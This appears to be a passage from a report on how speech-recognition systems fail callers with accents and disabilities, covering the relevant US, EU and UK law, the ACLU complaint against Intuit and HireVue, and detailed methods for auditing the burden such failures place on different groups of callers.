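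This rule would help a benefits claimant who uses a relay operator. It is less clear whether it covers a claimant with dysarthria who speaks to the line himself, though he could rely on the agency's general duties to communicate effectively. However, in an undated letter about earlier telecommunications rules, the Department of Justice noted many complaints that relay users still couldn't communicate with automated systems despite the rules.

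A business is still responsible when it buys the software from somebody else. eCFR's *Administrative methods* prohibits a business from using discriminatory methods "directly or through contractual or other arrangements", so a shop whose phone system shuts out deaf callers can't answer a complaint just by blaming the developer.

### The European Accessibility Act

The European Union regulates products before anyone complains. The European Accessibility Act, Directive 2019/882, has applied since 28 June 2025 to listed products and services, including computers, smartphones, cash machines, online shops and consumer banking. Its first annex requires a product that uses speech to offer an alternative to spoken input, so a bank's cash machine can't depend on voice alone, even if no disabled customer has asked for another option.

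The Act deals more with giving people an alternative when perception fails than with the failure itself. A manufacturer can comply by adding buttons without making the speech recogniser more accurate. Buttons wouldn't help a man who needs voice control because he can't use his hands. Other provisions on limited movement may help him, though none sets a maximum word error rate.

The list doesn't include welfare benefits, so the phone line in the example would usually fall under other national or European rules. A speaker that makes calls probably counts as communications equipment, while one that only plays music may not. Service firms with fewer than ten staff and no more than €2 million in turnover or assets are exempt. The Act covers commercial activity, so it probably doesn't apply to the volunteers.

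A company can also plead a "disproportionate burden". The test compares the cost of compliance with the company's overall costs and turnover, and with the estimated benefit to disabled people, taking into account how much and how often they use the product. This is closer to Calabresi's sum than the American test is. If disabled people have given up on a product because it never worked for them, their absence could count as evidence that few disabled people use it.

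### Accent and dialect

Someone with an accent has much less legal protection than someone with a disability. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires accommodation only for disabled people. Federal law on race and national origin mostly forbids treating people worse and doesn't impose a comparable duty to adapt. A customer who speaks African American English therefore can't demand, as a customer with dysarthria can, that a company modify its phone line. She would have to show that the line discriminates by race.

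The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations treat a person's linguistic characteristics as part of national origin, but courts let employers reject someone whose accent seriously interferes with the job. Manuel Fragante, who was from the Philippines, got the highest score on the written test for a clerk's job in Honolulu. The interviewers turned him down because they found his accent hard to understand. In 1989 a federal appeals court upheld their decision because the job involved talking to the public.

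Judging whether an accent interferes with a job becomes circular when the job requires speech recognition. An employer could buy a system that misrecognises Filipino accents, require staff to use it, and then find that a Filipino accent interferes with the job, even though the system it bought causes the interference. A court ought to ask whether people can understand the applicant and whether another system would recognise their speech.

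Few companies intend their software to fail Black callers, so a claim about an error gap usually has to rest on disparate impact, meaning that a neutral practice harms one group more without sufficient justification. These claims have become harder to bring. Since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), individuals can't sue federally funded bodies over disparate impact by race under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers many benefits agencies. Workers can still sue employers over disparate impact, but they may have to do so without the government's help. A 2025 executive order directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, to drop such claims. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the commission then told its offices to close disparate-impact charges by 30 September 2025.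 People whose charges were closed received letters allowing them to sue at their own expense.

American law has occasionally required an institution to adapt to a dialect. In 1979 a federal judge found that the schools in Ann Arbor, Michigan, hadn't taken account of the Black English that some children spoke at home. The district had to help teachers recognise the dialect and use that knowledge when teaching reading. The ruling was based on a law about language barriers in education, so it doesn't extend to phone lines.

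British law makes a similar distinction. The Equality Act 2010 requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people and forbids them to pass the cost on to the disabled person. Its definition of race covers colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins, so a Barnsley accent has no protection of its own. The caller in South Yorkshire would have a much stronger claim if the system misheard her because of a stroke than if it did so because of where she grew up, even if both calls went equally badly.

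### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

A deaf accent is both a way of pronouncing a language and a result of disability, so disability law protects people who have one. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which sells interview software, on behalf of a deaf Pawnee woman they call D.K. The account that follows consists of allegations from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025).

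D.K. began answering tax customers' questions for Intuit in late 2019. She asked for human captioning so she could follow the calls, but Intuit refused, and she used automatic captions. Customers rated her highly, but one of her scores was low because the software that checked how closely she followed a script didn't recognise all her words and marked her as departing from it. Her supervisors told her that nothing could make the score more accurate. Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chat.

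She earned bonuses every year, and in 2021 Intuit promoted her to a role supporting about 400 colleagues. After the 2023 tax season, she warned the head of the company's accessibility team that HireVue's video interviews might exclude disabled applicants. In 2024 she applied for a manager's job and had to take a HireVue interview herself. She asked again for human captioning. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles, but she found no such option and relied on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes when the interviewer used complicated words.

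Intuit rejected her that August. In September she received feedback that she should give more concise and direct answers and "practice active listening". In an account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called that comment "deeply offensive".

Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was "entirely without merit". Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said that Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment" in this interview. If he is right, the claim that bad transcripts lowered her score fails. The claim about captions could still hold, because she could have missed parts of the questions even if a human judged every reply.

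The complaint argues that the transcript of her interview was probably inaccurate, but doesn't include it. It cites a study in which several speech recognisers got half the words wrong on average for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Its case on race is weaker. It cites higher error rates for Indigenous speakers of English and argues that she probably scored lower for being both Indigenous and deaf, but it doesn't describe her as speaking an Indigenous dialect.

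The earlier trouble with the script score is the clearest example of the employee having to adapt. Intuit could easily have left that number out of her assessment, whether or not the developer fixed the recogniser. Instead, by her account, she lost the part of the job customers had praised her for. Moving her to chat protected her overall rating, so it had some value as an accommodation, but it fitted her work to the software's limits.

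No ruling or settlement appears to have become public. In *What's Up with AI and HR Tech Litigation?* (2026), Bussing noted that an administrative agency was handling the case, so outsiders can see little of its progress. She expected the companies to settle. The complaint went to both the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. The federal retreat from disparate impact won't necessarily end it, because it relies partly on state law and also alleges that Intuit failed to accommodate the complainant. But winning in Colorado may not be easy. A civil rights lawyer told the Denver magazine *5280* that a finding of probable cause from the state agency is like "a lightning strike out of the sky".

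In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) filed a complaint in California against another developer, Criteria. The complaint is mainly about a test of emotional intelligence, but the ACLU also raises concerns that Criteria's AI video tools work less well for disabled people, people with accents, and Black, Latino and Indigenous speakers.

Whether developers have to pay in such cases is still open. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that, in a lawsuit by job applicants against the software company Workday, a court held that a developer may be liable as an agent of the employers that use its product. Such liability would put some of the cost on developers, who can often prevent the errors most cheaply. The cost may not stay with them, because developers and employers can agree in their contracts which of them pays if an applicant sues. Bussing points out that the terms between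 Workday and its customers aren't known.

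## Measuring who bears the burden

A court or a buyer can't sensibly decide who should bear the burden of perception failures without knowing who bears it now. Accuracy tests don't measure this, because they leave out how many times a caller repeated herself, how long she waited and whether she rang again. *Speech AI for All* (Wenzel, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) lists measures that would help, such as the number of retries before a request succeeds and the share of people who give up, but none is widely used in the field yet.

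A doctors' surgery might want to know how well its automated phone line works for callers with different accents and speech disabilities. Its auditors would choose a task and agree on the groups with people who belong to them. They would recruit callers, including some who have stopped calling, and record how they speak. Then they would measure the burden on each group, compare the results and publish them.

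### The task and the groups

The task should be one callers need to finish, such as booking a same-day appointment, because the task determines which errors matter. Husain, Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested recognisers for an app that teaches English to people in India, Indonesia and Latin America. The recogniser the app had been using got 13% to 21% of words wrong, depending on the region, but it got only 53% to 55% of names right. A surgery that has to match callers to their medical records should therefore count errors in names and dates of birth separately.

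People may group themselves differently from the census categories an auditor could use. Liang and Wassink took their questionnaire to Seattle's Black Community Advisory Board and changed it after hearing the members' comments. In *A Cross-Community Agenda for Speech AI*, Teleki, Wenzel and colleagues (2026) propose pairing every average score with at least one evaluation in which the affected people decide what counts as success. Different groups may define success differently. In the research the paper reviews, people who stutter wanted control over whether a transcript keeps their repetitions, while people with aphasia preferred the cleanest version.

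Existing recordings seldom suit an audit, so an audit of one phone line will almost always need new ones. Metzger and colleagues found 39 collections of accented English for their test of 16 systems and could use only four. Some collections had no accent labels, some had no native speakers to compare with, some were too noisy, and the researchers were still waiting for permission to use others.

### Recruiting people who have left

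A list of recent callers leaves out everyone who has given up calling. The surgery can instead invite a random sample of patients from its register to take the survey. The invitation should go by letter or text, because people who can't use the phone line won't answer a survey on it.

A company without such a register has to look for former users in public. Liang and Wassink put up flyers in laundromats, grocery shops and churches, and asked people which voice technology they had stopped using and why. An audit could copy this method but drop their requirement that participants use voice technology regularly.

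### Natural and adapted speech

Each participant should make the request twice, once as she would to a human stranger and once as she normally would to a machine. Few people can speak naturally on demand, so the auditors could record the first version during a practice call with a receptionist and play it to the system.

If only the careful version works, the caller's effort is keeping the surgery's error rate down. If both versions work, someone should tell her she can stop making the effort. If neither works, she needs another way to book. The surgery can't tell from its logs which case applies, because they contain only the version she chose to use.

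Someone also has to transcribe what the callers said. Husain and colleagues found that professional transcribers got the names of local foods and bands wrong when they didn't know the region. The researchers instead used transcripts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference and had a person check 750 of them. This is cheap, but if Gemini and the recogniser make the same mistake, it counts as correct. Transcribers who grew up with the accent are safer, and the caller can settle any doubtful words.

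### What to count

No single number covers the burden, and each of the obvious ones can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by group | WER, plus errors on the words the task depends on | Callers may be keeping it low by changing how they speak |
| Attempts | Tries per request, with unfinished requests listed separately | People who give up early make few attempts |
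| Time to completion | From the first ring to the finished task, including repeat calls | Failed calls are often short |
| Corrections | Words respelled or retyped, plus time spent checking | An error nobody notices needs no correction |
| Enrolment time | Time spent recording samples or finding a setting | It comes before the first logged call |
| Refusals | Requests the system declines, and how many it had understood | A system that guesses instead refuses less |
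| Escalations and waits | Callers who ask for a person, callers who reach one, and minutes waited | A well-hidden option produces few requests |
| Abandonment | Callers who hang up, and people who stop calling for good | Logs miss people who never ring back |
| Reported distress | The same short questions for everyone, straight after the call | Answers depend on what people expected |

When Liang and Wassink asked participants how often they expected voice technology to understand people, 28% said always, 54% said about three quarters of the time, and 19% said half the time or less. Someone who expects to be misunderstood half the time may report little distress at a failure that would infuriate somebody else. Auditors should therefore ask callers what they expected before the call as well as how they felt after it.

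It is also unclear how differences in WER affect users' experience. Teleki and colleagues ask whether users can reliably tell a system with a 5% error rate from one with 10%. An audit that records errors, attempts and distress for the same callers could help answer that.

### When the ratio and the gap disagree

Auditors can compare two groups by subtraction or by division:

absolute gap = error rate of the worst-served group − error rate of the best-served group

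worst-to-best ratio = error rate of the worst-served group ÷ error rate of the best-served group

These measures can rank systems in opposite orders. In Ginjala and colleagues' results on Fair-Speech, for example, Black speakers had the highest error rate and white speakers the lowest with both models below.

| | wav2vec 2.0 | Qwen3-ASR-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| WER, Black speakers | 41.6% | 8.45% |
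| WER, white speakers | 26.3% | 2.79% |
| Absolute gap | 15.3 points | 5.7 points |
| Worst-to-best ratio | 1.58 | 3.03 |

Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers of all nine models. But the ratio between its error rates for different groups is nearly twice that of wav2vec 2.0, which got more than four in ten of Black speakers' words wrong. Ginjala and colleagues call wav2vec 2.0's result "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate along with the relative measure. A buyer who required a ratio below 2 would have to reject Qwen3-ASR-1.7B but could accept wav2vec 2.0.

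The ratio behaves this way because it grows quickly as the lower error rate approaches zero. If Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate fell by two points for both groups, the gap would stay at 5.7 points but the ratio would rise from 3 to about 8. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts wrong words or correct words. White speakers get 1.26 times as many words correct as Black speakers with wav2vec 2.0, and 1.06 times as many with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, so when the auditor counts correct words, the newer model looks fairer by both the gap and the ratio.

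The absolute gap is usually the better measure of burden because it shows how much extra work people have to do. In 1,000 dictated words, a Black speaker would have 153 more errors to fix than a white speaker with the older model, and 57 more with the newer one. The ratio is more useful for rare, serious errors. If a pharmacy's phone line gets the medicine wrong for one caller in 1,000 in one group and five in 1,000 in another, the gap is only 0.4 percentage points, but people in the second group face five times the risk.

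Lin and colleagues describe many other measures, some of which average the spread over all groups and so can hide one badly served group among several well-served ones. With Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, six of the seven ethnic groups on Fair-Speech had error rates between 2.8% and 4.4%. The standard deviation across all seven was 1.9 points, about a third of the gap for Black speakers, the seventh group.

Another measure, the Fairness Adjusted ASR Score, adds a penalty for unfairness to the error rate so that a leaderboard can rank systems by one number. Someone has to decide how much accuracy to trade for fairness, and Lin and colleagues ask researchers to state such choices openly. A surgery choosing a phone line would learn more from the separate numbers for each group.

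### A worked audit

Imagine that the surgery's auditors compare two groups of callers. In both groups, 92% of calls end with the caller getting what she rang for. Group A's callers spend an average of 25 seconds with the system, and 4% of them then wait six minutes for a receptionist. Group B's callers spend 70 seconds with the system, and 20% wait. The average time per call is

time with the system + share who wait × length of the wait

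| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Calls completed | 92% | 92% |
| Time with the system | 25 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Average wait for a person | 0.04 × 360 = 14 seconds | 0.20 × 360 = 72 seconds |
| Average total | 39 seconds | 142 seconds |

The completion rates are identical, but group B's callers spend more than three and a half times as long on each call. The difference is about 20 minutes a year for someone who calls once a month, and 57 hours a month across 2,000 monthly calls from group B.

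The surgery can also use the breakdown to decide what to change. Of the 103 extra seconds, 45 come from using the system and 58 from waiting. If the surgery hired enough staff to halve the wait, the difference would fall to 74 seconds. Better recognition could reduce both parts, because fewer callers would need a receptionist.

The average still doesn't show how unevenly the time is spread within group B. Four in five callers spend about a minute on the phone, while the rest spend more than seven. The auditors should report the length of the longest tenth of calls as well as the average, particularly for people who find speaking tiring.

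### Counting the people who left

All of those figures come from people who still use the line. Suppose that each group had 1,000 patients when the surgery installed it, and that 20 people in group A and 300 in group B have since stopped using it. If everyone now needs one appointment, a 92% completion rate in both groups means the line serves 902 of the 980 people left in group A and 644 of the 700 left in group B. That is 90% of the original group A and 64% of the original group B.

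The software can even seem to improve because people stop using it. If the 300 people who left group B had completed only 60% of their calls, the group's completion rate would have been about 82% at the start and 92% after they left, without any change to the software.

Not everyone who leaves is worse off. Perhaps 200 of the 300 now book online and prefer it. The surgery can reasonably count them as served, which raises group B's figure to 84%. The other 100 may be travelling to the front desk, relying on a daughter or going without. The auditors can find out only by asking, so they have to recruit former callers at the start.

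### Logs, diaries and matched recordings

Logs are the easiest source to collect, because the system already produces them. They cover every call and don't depend on anyone's memory. But they seldom record a caller's accent or disability, and they don't cover what happens after the call. They can also be wrong about the call itself, as in the freight negotiations described earlier, where one log contained words the agent had never said aloud.

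Diaries capture much of what logs miss, such as a wasted trip or an argument with a relative over a garbled message. But keeping a diary takes work, so few people take part, and those who do may notice annoyances they would otherwise have forgotten. Diary studies are therefore useful for identifying kinds of burden but give poor estimates of how common they are.

In a matched-recording test, people from different groups say the same words into similar equipment, and auditors run the recordings through the system. Auditors can replay the same files after every update, which they can't do with diaries. Keeping the words constant can also reveal gaps that don't show up in ordinary collections. On Common Voice, where people read different sentences, Ginjala and colleagues found almost no difference between men and women. On Fair-Speech, where everyone reads from the same prompts, Qwen3-ASR-0.6B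 made 2.4 times as many errors on men's speech as on women's. The two collections also have different speakers, so the prompts may not fully explain the difference in results.

Matched recordings measure errors well, but they don't capture most of the burden on callers, such as getting frustrated, waiting in a queue or rephrasing a request. The surgery could use the recordings to check each new version of the software, and test live calls with real patients once a year.

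### Cloned voices

Even matched recordings come from different people, who differ in more than accent. Voice cloning seems to offer a way around this. The software copies a voice from a short sample and can then read any text in that voice, so auditors can send a system exactly the same question in a dozen voices.

*The Voice Behind the Words* used this method on three models that answer spoken questions. The researchers cloned a male and a female voice for each of six accents and had every voice ask 40 questions, with and without hesitations. That made 960 recordings and, across the three models, 2,880 answers.

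The audit's findings depended on how the researchers scored the answers. When a language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, accent made no significant difference overall, partly because so many answers got a 3. When 18 people saw four answers at a time and picked the most and least helpful, the answers given to Eastern European and Chinese accents did significantly worse than those given to American ones. Asking people to choose between answers seems to reveal differences that a coarse rating misses.

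The answers were almost equally polite to everyone, and two of the three models transcribed all six accents about equally well. The researchers conclude that misheard words did not cause the weaker answers. The poorly rated answers tended to be short and generic.

The cloned accents may have been too mild to test speech recognition well. The small version of Whisper got 10.8% to 11.5% of the words wrong in every cloned accent. On real recordings from Common Voice, Ginjala and colleagues found that the same version got 17.6% wrong for Indian accents and 11.5% for American ones. The three models that answered the questions also labelled 95% of a sample of the cloned voices as American. Cloning may remove some of the pronunciation that causes errors, but the comparison is only weak evidence of this because the real recordings had different sentences and rougher sound. The researchers who used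 the cloned voices also concede that, with two voices per accent, they can't fully separate the effect of an accent from that of one person's voice or of the cloning.

Auditors who use synthetic speech should at least check that the words are intelligible. For *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, researchers ran 28,000 synthetic clips through two speech recognisers and kept the lower error rate. People then listened to about 100 clips per language that neither recogniser had transcribed perfectly and judged only 6% to 8% of them to be wrong, which means most of the apparent faults were recogniser errors. This check would not reveal an unconvincing accent, though, so someone who has the accent should also listen.

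A related technique lets people experience a system in someone else's voice. In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), 24 people spoke to a system and received replies as if they had a different accent or gender. Another 19 only listened to recorded exchanges. Several participants were offended when the AI asked a speaker they found clear to repeat the question in English. This could be a good way to show a design team what its users put up with. It is less suitable for measuring burden, because someone who briefly borrows an accent hasn't had years of being misheard.

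### Separating accent from noise and topic

Real calls differ in many ways at once. Statistical models can separate the causes, in the simplest case by treating the errors in a call as a sum:

errors = baseline + effect of group + effect of noise + effect of topic + effect of the individual speaker

Software estimates each effect from all the calls. The group effect is the difference that remains between callers from different groups whose calls have similar noise and topics. The last term matters because 50 calls from one man provide much more information about him than about everyone with his accent.

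Leaving out a relevant factor can make a comparison misleading. On Fair-Speech, Whisper-large-v3 had a word error rate of 8.2% for people whose first language is English and 3.8% for people whose first language is Mandarin. Ginjala and colleagues point out that the native English speakers in the collection are disproportionately Black or Native American, so the difference mostly reflects the racial gap in error rates, not an advantage for second-language speakers.

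Recording quality can mislead in the same way. In *ACES*, Parekh (2026) measured a 21-point gap in error rate between accents, using 100 Common Voice recordings for each. The error rate for Welsh speakers was 39.4%, about the same as for Indian speakers and twice as high as for Americans. Some of the Welsh error rate could come from a few volunteers with bad microphones, since Parekh did not control for recording conditions.

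However, too much adjustment can hide a burden. Say that group B's error rate is 12 points higher than group A's, but only 5 points higher among callers with equally clear lines, because people in group B tend to have cheaper phones. A developer deciding whether to collect more accented speech needs to know the 5-point gap, but callers experience the full 12-point gap. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that the compression used on phone lines degrades women's voices more than men's, so an auditor who adjusted for sound quality would remove a gap that the phone system had created. Auditors should publish the gap before and after adjustment, and explain what they adjusted for.

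### Small groups and privacy

The fewer people in a group, the more its measured error rate depends on luck. This especially affects the gap between the worst and best groups, because auditors pick those groups after seeing the results. If ten groups all had a true error rate of 10%, and each estimate were typically off by two points, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates would still average about six points.

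Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues had this problem when they counted how often three models gave off-topic replies. The rates ranged from 15% to 33% across combinations of accent and gender. With 40 questions per combination, that is about six replies versus 13, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor would need about 85 replies from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference that large, and more when comparing a dozen groups. Their definition also fixed the average rate at 25%, however good or bad the model was, because it classed the lowest-scoring quarter of each model's replies as low quality.

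Ginjala and colleagues left out any group with fewer than 50 recordings. Such a cut-off avoids false alarms but excludes the people auditors most need to hear about. People who stutter, speak with a strong Scottish accent and have had a stroke will never form a large group. Teleki and colleagues suggest studying a few such people individually. Auditors don't need statistics to report, for example, that a man rang five times and never got an appointment.

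The auditors need the caller's permission, because a description that specific could identify him to his neighbours. The recordings also contain voices, names and symptoms. The auditors can store names separately from audio, delete recordings after scoring them, and merge small groups in the published tables. They should ask callers to describe their own accent or disability rather than have software guess, since a guess might be wrong or reveal something the caller had chosen not to disclose. Each group should also have a say in what happens to its recordings after the audit, as some people who stutter have requested.

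### Gaming the results

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people start aiming for it. Teleki and colleagues apply this to speech technology. Their main example is a public leaderboard that ranks speech recognisers by a single word error rate (WER) averaged over many unrelated tests. Developers can move up the ranking without improving anything a particular user needs.

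Measures of burden are just as easy to game. If a contract rewards short calls, the supplier can make the system hang up after one failed attempt. If it rewards fewer escalations, the supplier can hide the option to speak to a receptionist, and if it rewards fewer refusals, the supplier can make the system guess. Each trick improves one measure but worsens another, so publishing all the measures makes the tricks easier to spot. The auditors can also keep some test recordings secret and have people from each group make unannounced calls.

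One audit isn't enough, because software changes. Developers already check new versions on mainstream American English. The surgery could use its contract to require the same check on its own callers' accents, and refuse any update that fails.

### Who should run it and who should pay

Developers have the best access to their own systems but the least reason to publish bad news about them. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with what companies disclosed. It includes the racial gap that Koenecke and colleagues measured in five companies' speech recognisers, and classes it as a risk that the companies disclosed neither before nor after. The public learned about the gap because university researchers tested the systems.

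Outsiders, however, can't see waiting times or abandoned calls. The surgery can see both, and it is often the only party that can follow a call from the first ring to the appointment. Lin and colleagues note that several companies may build and own different parts of a speech system, so nobody is clearly responsible when the system fails someone. Making the surgery responsible for the audit would solve that problem for the caller, and the surgery could then pursue its supplier.

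The surgery shouldn't audit itself, though. An independent team could choose the sample, take the measurements and publish the results without anyone's approval. People from the groups concerned should be paid to help plan the audit and interpret its findings. It would be better for a health authority or regulator to pick the auditors, because the surgery or the developer may pick lenient ones.

Paying 200 participants for an hour and a half each, at the roughly $26 an hour that the Speech Accessibility Project pays, would cost about $7,800, plus the wages of the auditors and transcribers. That is a lot for one surgery, but many surgeries use the same product, so a regional health body could test it once for all of them and bill the developer for the part that concerns the recogniser. Each surgery would then only have to check what it controls, such as its queue, its menu and how easily a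 caller can reach the front desk.
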